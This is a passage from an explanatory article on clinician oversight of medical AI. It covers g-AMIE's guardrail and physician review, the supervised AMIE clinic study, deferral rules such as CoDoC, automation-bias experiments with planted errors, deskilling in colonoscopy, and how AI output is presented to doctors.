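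A separate guardrail agent screens each message before the patient sees it. It looks for any diagnosis specific to her and any personal recommendation, such as a drug, test, referral or lifestyle change. If it finds one, it rewrites the message, making at most three attempts per turn to limit her wait. The dialogue agent already has instructions not to give such advice, but a model trained to be helpful may give it when worried patients press for answers. When an actor playing a patient asked g-AMIE whether the problem could be cancer, it replied that it couldn't "provide a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities at this time".

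After the conversation, a third agent writes a SOAP note, which is a medical record in a standard format. The letters stand for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and examination findings), assessment (the likely diagnoses) and plan. The agent writes the sections in that order so that it bases the diagnosis on facts it has already recorded. It then drafts a message to the patient explaining the proposed diagnosis and the next steps.

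A primary care physician reviews the transcript, note and draft message side by side on an editing screen that Vedadi and colleagues designed with ten outpatient doctors. The physician can edit the note and the message and check either against the transcript. The woman hears no diagnosis until the physician either approves the message for release or asks for a follow-up consultation.

### What the reviewers added

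Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE in 60 simulated cases. Actors played each case three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had to take a history without giving individual advice, then write a note and a draft message. Experienced physicians reviewed the results without knowing who or what had taken the history, and independent physicians then rated everything.

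| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First-listed diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

The guardrail did not work perfectly. Raters found possible advice in 10% of g-AMIE's consultations and definite advice in none, whereas the physicians clearly broke the rule in 15% of theirs. One physician told a patient that blood work was on its way before the reviewer had agreed to it. It is not always clear what counts as advice, though. In one borderline case, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. Only one rater judged each consultation, and in earlier work three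 raters had agreed on only 80% of messages.

g-AMIE's diagnoses scored much higher than the human clinicians' did, but the clinicians were doing an unfamiliar job. Physicians learn to take a history by forming a diagnosis and testing it aloud with the patient. In this study they had to work by text and keep the diagnosis to themselves, with no training in the format. Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading the results as a comparison of AI and clinicians in ordinary practice. An automated rater scored the diagnoses against the answers written into each case. By the same method, g-AMIE's management plans covered only 38.5% of the steps the case writers expected, slightly more than either human group's plans.

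Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than conducting a full consultation by text, though this is an estimate because the consultation time came from an earlier study. In the g-AMIE trial itself, the system's cases took slightly longer to review than those from human clinicians, probably because its notes were longer. In interviews, the reviewers said the work was tiring.

The most awkward result for the design is that the reviewer's edits made the diagnosis worse more often than they improved it. Across the 60 g-AMIE scenarios, the edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in four, made no difference in 43 and reduced it in 13. Reviewers approved 93.3% of the messages to patients, but independent physicians judged that the reviewer had failed to edit the message appropriately in 43.3% of the g-AMIE cases.

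Edits helped more often when the original diagnosis came from a human clinician, partly because those diagnoses were more likely to be wrong. Even random edits would tend to improve wrong diagnoses and damage correct ones, so this pattern does not prove that the reviewers had particular difficulty with AI diagnoses. The reviewers also had no training for the task and could not contact the patient to resolve doubts.

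The way the notes were scored may also be partly at fault. Many edits added an urgent referral or removed an invented detail, which a score for diagnostic quality may not capture. Reviewers thought about 40% of note sections needed a clinically relevant change, yet the independent raters saw no reliable improvement, so experienced physicians evidently disagree about what a good note contains. This is a problem for hospitals as well as for the study, because a hospital that relies on one physician's approval relies on that physician's opinion.

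Some errors are easy to miss on the editing screen. In one case, g-AMIE's note omitted the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely because that pain was supposedly absent. The note is coherent, so a reviewer would have to check the transcript to find the mistake. Such inventions and omissions affected 12.5% of g-AMIE's notes, about the same rate as in the human clinicians' notes. Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected the invented details, which is the best evidence in the trial that the review helped.

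Approval also gives the patient a doctor who is accountable for the advice and can stop a dangerous message. Sixty scenarios are barely enough to test whether doctors do stop such messages. If one draft in 100 were dangerous, 60 drafts would more likely than not contain none.

### Live supervision: AMIE in a Boston clinic

A supervisor who watches the conversation can step in before it goes further. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, can correct a reply or take over the conversation, and writes a summary for the patient at the end. Although 15 minutes is quick for a doctor with other work to do, a frightened patient can act on a wrong reply before the doctor reviews it. Therabot, a mental-health chatbot, alerts clinicians who can contact the patient within minutes.

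Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, used closer supervision when they tried AMIE on real patients. The study ran from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Adults with an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand.

This version of AMIE did not have g-AMIE's rule against individual advice. It took a history, tested its differential diagnosis and asked the patient to confirm a summary. It then told the patient which diagnoses were possible, presenting them tentatively as matters to discuss with a doctor. Patients therefore saw possible diagnoses before their own physician did. As a safeguard, another physician watched the chat over a shared screen, with camera and microphone off.

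The supervising physicians had to stop a chat if there was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or somebody else, if the AI caused significant distress, if there was potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. After each chat, the supervisor spoke with the patient on the same call to answer questions and correct any errors. The patient's own clinician received the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

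The study's preprint has a headline figure of 100 patients, while the version that *The Lancet* published in October 2026 has 98, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Both figures come from the same 114 people who started, 14 of whom dropped out because of technical problems, departures from the protocol or conditions that the study excluded. The other 100 completed the chat, but two did not have their appointment. One was outside Massachusetts on the day of her video visit, which state law did not allow, and the other's symptoms had gone. The preprint's main analyses also use the remaining 98.

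No supervisor had to stop a chat, but supervisors still contributed to some of them. The preprint lists three occasions on which a supervisor spoke to the patient about the chat's content. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* gives higher figures for the *Lancet* version, with one invented statement and five clinical clarifications. The *Lancet* version may count minor remarks more strictly.

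Zero stops in 100 chats is also only limited evidence of safety. If 3% of such chats needed stopping, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no stops in 100. The true rate could therefore be near 3%, or 30,000 chats in every million. The patients also knew that a doctor was watching, so they may have behaved differently from someone alone with a chatbot.

A supervised conversation can harm a patient without meeting any of the criteria. TechTarget reports that one clinician noticed that a patient seemed more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a blood cancer, as a possible diagnosis. The supervisor could explain the word only after the patient had read it.

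### How good were AMIE's diagnoses?

Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output worked out the final diagnosis from the patient's records. AMIE's differential included that diagnosis in 90% of cases, ranked it in the top three in 75%, and ranked it first in 56%. The 56% is well below g-AMIE's 81.7% in simulation, though the two studies used different models, cases and scoring methods.

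No diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases. Many urgent complaints get better by themselves, and the doctor's best guess then stays on the record. The patient's clinician could read AMIE's list before making that guess. If the list influenced the clinician, AMIE's accuracy would look better than it was. Brodeur and colleagues found that accuracy was still high in the 46 cases where a test confirmed the diagnosis, so this influence is unlikely to explain the whole result.

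A panel of physicians also compared AMIE's differentials and management plans with those of the patients' own clinicians, without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the differential or in the appropriateness and safety of the plan. With 98 patients, this doesn't establish that the two were equally good. The clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. AMIE tended to list more possible diagnoses, which can lead to more tests. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians could examine the patients and see their medical records, and they could also read AMIE's transcript.

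Clinicians returned 60 surveys about their appointments, and in 16 they said they had not had a chance to look at the AMIE transcript or summary beforehand. In 33 of the other 44, they said it had helped them prepare, and in 57% of the 44 they said it had probably or definitely changed what they did. Staff sent the transcripts by email because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records. A hospital that relies on the patient's own clinician to catch a chatbot's mistakes would first have to make sure the clinician gets the transcript or summary in time to read it.

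The study had one arm, in which every patient used AMIE, so nobody knows how the same appointments would have gone without it. In interviews, patients and clinicians described better conversations, but with no ordinary appointments for comparison, the title of a Google notice by Schaekermann (2026), *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, is optimistic.

The setting was narrow too. All the patients came from one academic practice, had a laptop or desktop computer, and had English listed as their main language in their records. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnancy and mental-health complaints, so the study offers no evidence on whether AMIE can recognise a heart attack and send the patient to hospital, or how it would handle someone who is suicidal. Halfway through, the team switched to Gemini 2.5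 Flash because the original model was too slow. Google's parent company paid for the research, which Google Research fairly presents as a first step beyond simulated cases.

Each patient in the study needed two clinicians, one to watch the chat and one for the appointment. That is reasonable for a first safety test, but a health system short of doctors could not run a chatbot this way.

### Deferral

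A deferral rule saves clinicians' time by giving them only some of the cases, and in principle it is simple. For a patient with characteristics x, the model should answer only when

L_model(x) < L_clinician(x) + c

where L_model(x) is the expected loss from the model's errors, L_clinician(x) is the expected loss from the clinician's errors, and c is the cost of the review. An expected loss is the harm from each possible error multiplied by its probability. The clinician's errors belong in the rule because handing over a case does not guarantee the right answer. The review cost includes the clinician's time and any harm to the patient from waiting.

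Suppose a model uses photographs of moles to choose between reassurance and a biopsy. A missed melanoma counts as 100 units of harm, an unnecessary biopsy as 10 and a dermatologist's review as 2. The dermatologist misses 20% of melanomas and orders a biopsy for 10% of harmless moles. If p is the probability of melanoma, the model's expected loss is 100p for reassurance and 10(1 − p) for a biopsy, and it chooses the option with the smaller loss. The dermatologist's expected loss, excluding the harm of the review itself, is 0.2 × 100p for missed melanomas plus 0.1 × 10(1 − p) for unnecessary biopsies.

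| Probability of melanoma | Model's better option, and its expected loss | Dermatologist's expected loss plus review | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Reassure: 1.0 | 1.2 + 2 = 3.2 | Model |
| 10% | Biopsy: 9.0 | 2.9 + 2 = 4.9 | Dermatologist |
| 60% | Biopsy: 4.0 | 12.4 + 2 = 14.4 | Model |

With these numbers, the dermatologist reviews the cases between about 4% and 24%. Below that range the model reassures the patient, and above it the model orders a biopsy without human review.

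The rule depends on well-calibrated probabilities. If the model assigns 1% to a group of patients whose true risk is 10%, it reassures them all, and the expected loss is 10 units per patient instead of the 4.9 expected with a dermatologist's review. Poor calibration is a bigger problem here than when a clinician reviews every output, because it can remove the clinician from the case altogether. The error can then continue until someone audits the cases that were not referred.

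The review cost needs the same scrutiny. If it rises above about 6.4 units in this example, the model never defers to the dermatologist, even though neither has become more accurate. A cost that high could be right where a review means waiting six months, but a company could also set it that high to save money, and the patient couldn't tell which was the reason.

The example also assumes that the dermatologist misses 20% of melanomas at every level of risk. A real dermatologist would probably miss fewer of the obvious ones, so a good rule should account for how clinicians perform on similar cases. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which estimates this from past cases. For each past case, CoDoC needs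 the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It uses these to find the scores at which the clinician is more reliable than the model, and it defers new cases with those scores to the clinician. It doesn't need the images or any change to the underlying model, so a hospital could add it to a commercial product.

On mammograms from a British screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading by radiologists, with the same rate of missed cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial AI systems tested. These tests used old cases that clinicians had already read. In live use, radiologists would know that the system had flagged the cases they received as difficult, which might change how they read them.

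CoDoC depends on a score that helps predict when the model is wrong, which a conversational system may not have. Brodeur and colleagues extracted the probabilities that AMIE assigned to its diagnoses during each chat. AMIE's confidence rose as the chats went on, but it was not associated with whether the diagnoses were right, so a deferral rule based on it would have handed the wrong patients to clinicians. This was an exploratory analysis of fewer than 100 cases, so other measures of uncertainty might still work.

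A chatbot can also defer when it has no answer. ASHABot, which Vedadi and colleagues describe, answers questions from community health workers in India over WhatsApp. It sends questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply that is then used to improve the bot's knowledge base. This catches gaps in the bot's knowledge, but a fluent wrong answer would not be sent to the nurse-midwives.

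Other systems defer to a clinician by topic or risk. Mo excludes high-risk conversations from the start. Included Health, a US virtual care company, uses a classifier trained on 200 earlier conversations to sort its patients' chats into standard, high-risk and emergency. During a pilot in 2025, its clinicians also reviewed every clinical chat daily for seven weeks. Such an audit can find cases the classifier wrongly left to the model, but only afterwards. The company reports that 96% of the responses were accurate and that none left a safety risk unaddressed, but it was assessing its own product.

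A rule based on topic also depends on identifying the topic correctly. In the Boston study, clinic staff checked the reason for each appointment before anyone spoke to AMIE, but it emerged during the chat that two patients had come about something the study excluded. One case was related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, and neither reason appeared in the patient's booking.

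## How clinicians miss a model's errors

A clinician who reviews a model's output can make two mistakes, accepting a wrong output or overriding a right one. Suppose a share e of the outputs is wrong, the clinician accepts a wrong output with probability m, and the clinician overrides a right one with probability o. The errors that get through make up e × m of all cases, and the right outputs that the clinician spoils make up (1 − e) × o, so

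final error = e × m + (1 − e) × o

Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time, and a clinician accepts 60% of its wrong outputs and overrides 3% of its right ones. In 10,000 cases, the model makes 500 errors. The clinician corrects 200 of these but wrongly overrides 285 of the 9,500 right outputs. That leaves 585 errors, so the review raises the error rate from 5% to 5.85%.

Review reduces errors only if the clinician corrects more outputs than they spoil:

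e × (1 − m) > (1 − e) × o

With e at 5% and m at 60%, the clinician improves on the model only if o is below 2.1%. With o at 3%, the same clinician improves on the model only if the model is wrong more than 7% of the time. A more accurate model is therefore harder for the same reviewer to improve on. When e is 5%, there are 19 right outputs for every wrong one, so a rise of one percentage point in o cancels a fall of 19 points in m. If a warning to be sceptical cut m from 60% to 45% but raised o from 3% to 4%, the final error would rise from 5.85% to 6.05%.

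The formula simplifies by counting each output as either right or wrong. It also assumes that a clinician who rejects a wrong output then finds the right answer, though they might make another mistake instead. And it treats m and o as fixed, although a clinician may become less watchful as errors become rarer.

The comparison also counts all errors equally. If a missed wrong output did ten times as much harm as a needless override, the review in the example would cut total harm by about a third. Its baseline is the model acting alone. If clinicians without the model would be wrong in 15% of cases, a final error rate of 5.85% would be a large improvement for patients.

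### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias makes m larger. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnostic reasoning, the clearest experimental estimate comes from a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image they saw a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

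Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

Clinicians can also overlook findings that a system did not flag. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Because the same readers worked under both conditions, the comparison shows that with the AI they missed cancers they would otherwise have found.

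Experience seems to help clinicians catch a model's errors, but not reliably. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Residents in their first three years chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Those in their fourth and fifth years did so in 90.7% of cases when it was right and 89.3% when it was wrong.

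*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern among nine readers of brain scans. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 23.3% unremarkable with the AI and 63.3% without it. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable either way. However, each percentage comes from only 30 readings, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study were clearly susceptible to automation bias.

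Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

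Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the loss on the affected cases was about 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from good advice that the second group didn't get. It also had no untrained group, as Sánchez points out, so it cannot show whether the course made the doctors less susceptible to the errors.

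People also defer to other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Replacing the model with a confident colleague would still leave some of the problem.

### Doctors who stopped most of the unsafe advice

Intensive-care doctors did much better in a simulation by Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. Each of 38 doctors assessed six patients with sepsis in a mock ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI recommendation and said whether they would stop a machine from giving the recommended doses automatically. The researchers had invented the recommendations,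 and a third were unsafe.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, so m is 17%. The abstract gives 92%, which also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion. Asking would probably have prevented the harm, provided a senior doctor was available. The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations.

Conditions were favourable for catching the errors, because the unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors were not rushed, and they had chosen their own dose before seeing the AI's. Even so, the 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data looked back at the chart and the monitor no more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. They spent more time looking at the AI's screen, but did not spend more time on its explanations. They seem to have noticed that a dose was odd without investigating why. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried three times to change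 the doctor's mind, and two junior doctors gave in.

A pilot study gives both m and o directly. For *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through an online panel. Each participant judged 21 recommendations, 11 of them wrong. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones. On average they reported less trust in the wrong recommendations but often accepted them anyway, so a hospital that surveys its staff about trust won't learn how often they catch errors.

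Putting these rates into the formula gives a rough comparison. For the radiologists, m is the share of ratings that were wrong after a wrong suggestion, and o is the share that were wrong after a right suggestion.

| Reviewers | m | o | Final error if the model is wrong 5% of the time | Review helps if the model is wrong more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician in the example above | 60% | 3% | 5.9% | 7% of the time |
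| Inexperienced radiologists | 80.2% | 20.3% | 23.3% | 51% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 54.5% | 17.7% | 19.5% | 28% |
| Intensive-care doctors | 17% | 29% | 28.4% | 26% |
| Nurses and physicians in the pilot | 50% | 16.5% | 18.1% | 25% |

The intensive-care doctors caught the most errors, but they have the highest final error rate in the table because they also rejected so much safe advice. The pilot's participants were far more credulous, but their review breaks even at almost the same model error rate. In the pilot, 52% of the recommendations were wrong, and the participants' review reduced errors to 34% of final decisions. If the model had been wrong only 5% of the time, the same behaviour would have more than tripled the errors.

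The values of o in the table are probably too high, so the table is not a reliable forecast. Doctors disagree about the best dose in sepsis, so one who stopped a safe recommendation might have prescribed something equally safe. Radiologists also disagree about BI-RADS ratings without AI. In the pilot, Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing answers as rejections. But even if all 50 concerned right recommendations, o is still 9.8% without them, and the final error with the better model would be about 12%.

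### What planted errors can show

All of these experiments had far higher error rates than a hospital would tolerate in a real product: 30% in the main part of the mammography study, a third in the simulated ward and about half in the pilot. The researchers used high rates to keep the number of cases manageable. If the model had erred 2% of the time, each radiologist in the study by Dratsch and colleagues would have had to read 600 mammograms to see 12 wrong suggestions.

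Experiments with a high rate of planted errors can show that wrong advice changes decisions, and random assignment can rule out that the cases with wrong advice were simply harder. Researchers can also compare groups, such as junior and senior residents facing the same cases. But a hospital can't use the results to determine what m will be on its own wards, and it isn't obvious whether the experimental estimates are too high or too low.

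Frequent errors in a study may make participants more wary, which would make the measured m lower than in practice. This is especially likely in the pilot, where participants learned after each case whether the advice had been right. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography study would have had the opposite effect. Participants also knew that no patient would suffer, and those judging a vignette could not examine the patient, order a test or wait a day to see what happened.

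Clinicians can spot an extreme dose more easily than a plausible wrong diagnosis. Real models may also fail more often on difficult cases, such as a faint shadow on a mammogram, where the clinician is more likely to be wrong too. Researchers who plant errors in otherwise easy cases could therefore underestimate m. The mix of patients also complicates the estimate. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that an unusually high share of cancers may shift a radiologist's threshold for calling an image abnormal.

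### When clinicians don't use good advice

Over-reliance raises m, and under-reliance raises o. The best-known example of a model's help making little difference is a late-2023 trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty US doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult vignettes. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites. All the doctors had to list three possible diagnoses, give the evidence for and against each, and say what they would do next.

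The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial could not rule out a modest benefit. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities? (2026)* contrasts such results with the "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics, the expectation that people and computers do better together. It also notes that such tests leave out much of clinical practice.

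Some of the doctors may have had the right answer on their screens and rejected it, but others may never have seen it because their questions were too vague. Goh and colleagues had carefully developed the prompt for the model-only test, while the doctors had to write their own, and eight of the 50 had never used a language model. A missed answer of this kind isn't an override in the formula, which assumes that the clinician sees the output, but the patient still loses the benefit.

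The trial is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 is several generations old and doctors have had three more years of practice with chatbots. Later studies have found gains, including better-rated diagnoses and treatment plans in the Kenyan trial, where AI Consult checked the record without clinicians having to ask. Even there, clinical officers who were shown sound advice often ignored it or followed only part of it.

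### Why errors are hard to catch

Some outputs are much easier to check than others. A doctor can check a box drawn around a possible polyp by looking inside it, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI has helped more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, but no trial has tested that explanation. The mammography study suggests that seeing the image isn't always enough to catch a model's errors, perhaps because a BI-RADS rating is a judgement about the whole image.

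Other errors can't be seen in any single case. Sánchez describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that selected US patients for extra care. The algorithm used past spending to estimate illness. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so it underestimated how ill Black patients were. In a simulation, using a direct measure of illness instead raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor looking at one patient's score would have had little reason to suspect an error. Poor calibration also becomes apparent only over many patients.

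Checking also takes time. Suppose an independent check takes four minutes and the model is wrong in one case out of 20. The clinician then spends an average of 80 minutes on checks for every error the model makes, or 200 minutes for every error caught if they catch 40% of them. A GP with ten-minute appointments can't spend four minutes checking every output. If the practice bought the model to save time, proper checks may use up the time saved, and a quick glance will probably miss more errors.

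The experiments provide little evidence of how much m rises under time pressure. The doctors in the simulated ward had no time pressure. In the pilot, one group had 45 seconds per case and the other had no limit, but the two groups also saw different cases, so Choudhury and colleagues did not attribute any difference to time.

Alert overload occurs when a system raises so many alerts that its users stop considering each one. In an extreme case, the first Epic sepsis model raised 6,971 alerts at the University of Michigan. A nurse who dismissed them all would have been right 6,128 times and would have ignored 843 patients with sepsis. If every mistake counted equally, dismissing every alert would be better than acting on every alert. Staff who learn to dismiss the alerts are responding sensibly to their experience, but the hospital has the model for the few alerts that are correct. The Michigan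 figures do not measure how often staff dismissed alerts.

A very accurate model's errors are hard to catch because they are rare. If the model is wrong once in 100 cases, a doctor who reviews 20 outputs a day sees about one error a working week, and can't predict when. In a 2024 commentary summarised in AHRQ's *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024), Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter warn against relying on human vigilance for this kind of work. Clearer displays may help, but they don't give the doctor more time to review each output.

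### Does AI erode clinicians' skills?

A clinician needs to be able to do the task to recognise when a model has done it badly. If regular use of AI weakens that ability, m could rise over the years without any change in the model.

The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible polyps on the screen as the doctor withdraws the camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, comparing colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. The odds of detection were still lower after exposure to AI when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

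Something else might have changed when the AI was introduced. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The patients may also have differed. If doctors tended to use the AI on patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, they would have found fewer in the rest even without any loss of skill.

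The Polish researchers defended their interpretation in comments to The Hospitalist. They said the drop pointed to a real change in behaviour because it appeared in several centres and among most of the endoscopists, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. That pattern makes a fluke at one hospital a less likely explanation, but a heavier workload could have affected several centres at once.

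A newer trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss in polyp detection. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
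|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. Their rate afterwards was higher than at the start, but not significantly, and the difference almost disappeared after adjustment (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). They had also gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a small loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

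The two studies are compatible. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors without AI during a period when they were using it for other patients, whereas Pedersen and colleagues tested them after the AI was no longer available. Doctors may look less carefully while they are used to AI prompts, then recover when they know that no prompts are coming. That would be a change of habit more than a loss of skill, though it could still harm patients if the AI broke down for a day.

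Neither study measured how well doctors catch the AI's errors, and neither followed people who had trained with AI from the start. Even the inexperienced endoscopists in Norway had each already done at least 100 colonoscopies. If trainees never learn to find polyps without AI, comparing the same doctors before and after AI will not show the problem, because these trainees have no earlier skill to lose.

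### Can clinicians guarantee safety?

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *The BMJ*, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor follows the tool, the patient may have a needless biopsy. A doctor who overrides it has to document the reasons and reassure the patient, and may be liable if the tool was right and the cancer goes untreated for longer.

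Disagreeing with the tool is therefore a greater burden on the doctor than agreeing, which gives even a well-informed doctor a reason to accept a doubtful output. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. According to Toro-Tobon and colleagues, this assumes that clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention can reliably correct complex software while caring for patients. They conclude that developers are passing responsibility for safety to doctors, who cannot serve as a failsafe.

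Abulibdeh and colleagues, in a *Lancet* Viewpoint quoted in HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), write that clinicians' review of model outputs often becomes cursory approval. The legal paper *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2026) finds growing evidence that clinicians are poorly prepared to do this review.

The best reply is that much of this is true, but the way hospitals set up the review is to blame. In Duke Health's *Comment*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue that oversight can protect patients if clinicians know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge them and can intervene in practice. A doctor with 20 seconds and no way to stop an order meets few of these conditions, so that doctor's failures are weak evidence of what a properly supported reviewer could do. In The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of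 Medical AI* (2026), Price similarly proposes giving clinicians clear and limited roles, with training and continued monitoring.

The intensive-care simulation gives this reply some support. Doctors who had time, a full set of data and the power to stop a dose stopped most of the dangerous doses, but they let 17% of them through and rejected many safe ones. The doctors in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice despite their training. No experiment described here tested whether supplying the four conditions lowers m without raising o.

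Clinician review can be useful even if it doesn't catch every error. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists using AI found a larger share of cancers than radiologists without it, at the same specificity, although some presumably followed the AI into mistakes. This result counters the view that clinicians and AI can't work well together, but Toro-Tobon and colleagues make a narrower claim. Although a review that stops 40% of dangerous errors may save lives, the developer still can't treat the other 60% as the doctor's responsibility.

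A hospital that relies on review therefore needs to know its own m and o. Sánchez proposes studying how often clinicians override a system as a possible safety indicator, but that rate is ambiguous by itself. Suppose the model is wrong 5% of the time and clinicians override 5% of its outputs. The final decisions could contain no errors, if clinicians caught every one, or be wrong 10% of the time, if they accepted every error and overrode only correct outputs. To find out which is happening, the hospital has to sample both accepted and overridden outputs and determine what was actually wrong with the patients.

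## How to present output to a clinician

Without changing the model, a hospital can try to lower m, the chance that a clinician accepts a wrong output, and o, the chance that a clinician overrides a right one. It can change when the output appears, whether it is worded as an instruction or a description, how it shows confidence, and what explanation comes with it.

### Before or after the clinician's own judgement

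The argument for showing the output second is that it reduces anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. A radiologist who reads "benign" before looking at a mammogram may search the image for reasons to agree. One who has already written down "suspicious" before reading "benign" has a reason to look again. But a doctor's own first impression is also an anchor, and a doctor who has committed to it may reject good advice. Showing the output first could therefore raise m, and showing it second could raise o.

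*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, found that AI advice anchored participants' decisions, and more strongly under time pressure. This is a problem in busy hospitals, where the clinicians who most need to form their own view before seeing the AI's advice have the least time to do so. More experienced participants relied less on the AI, which may protect them from bad advice but could also make them underuse good advice.

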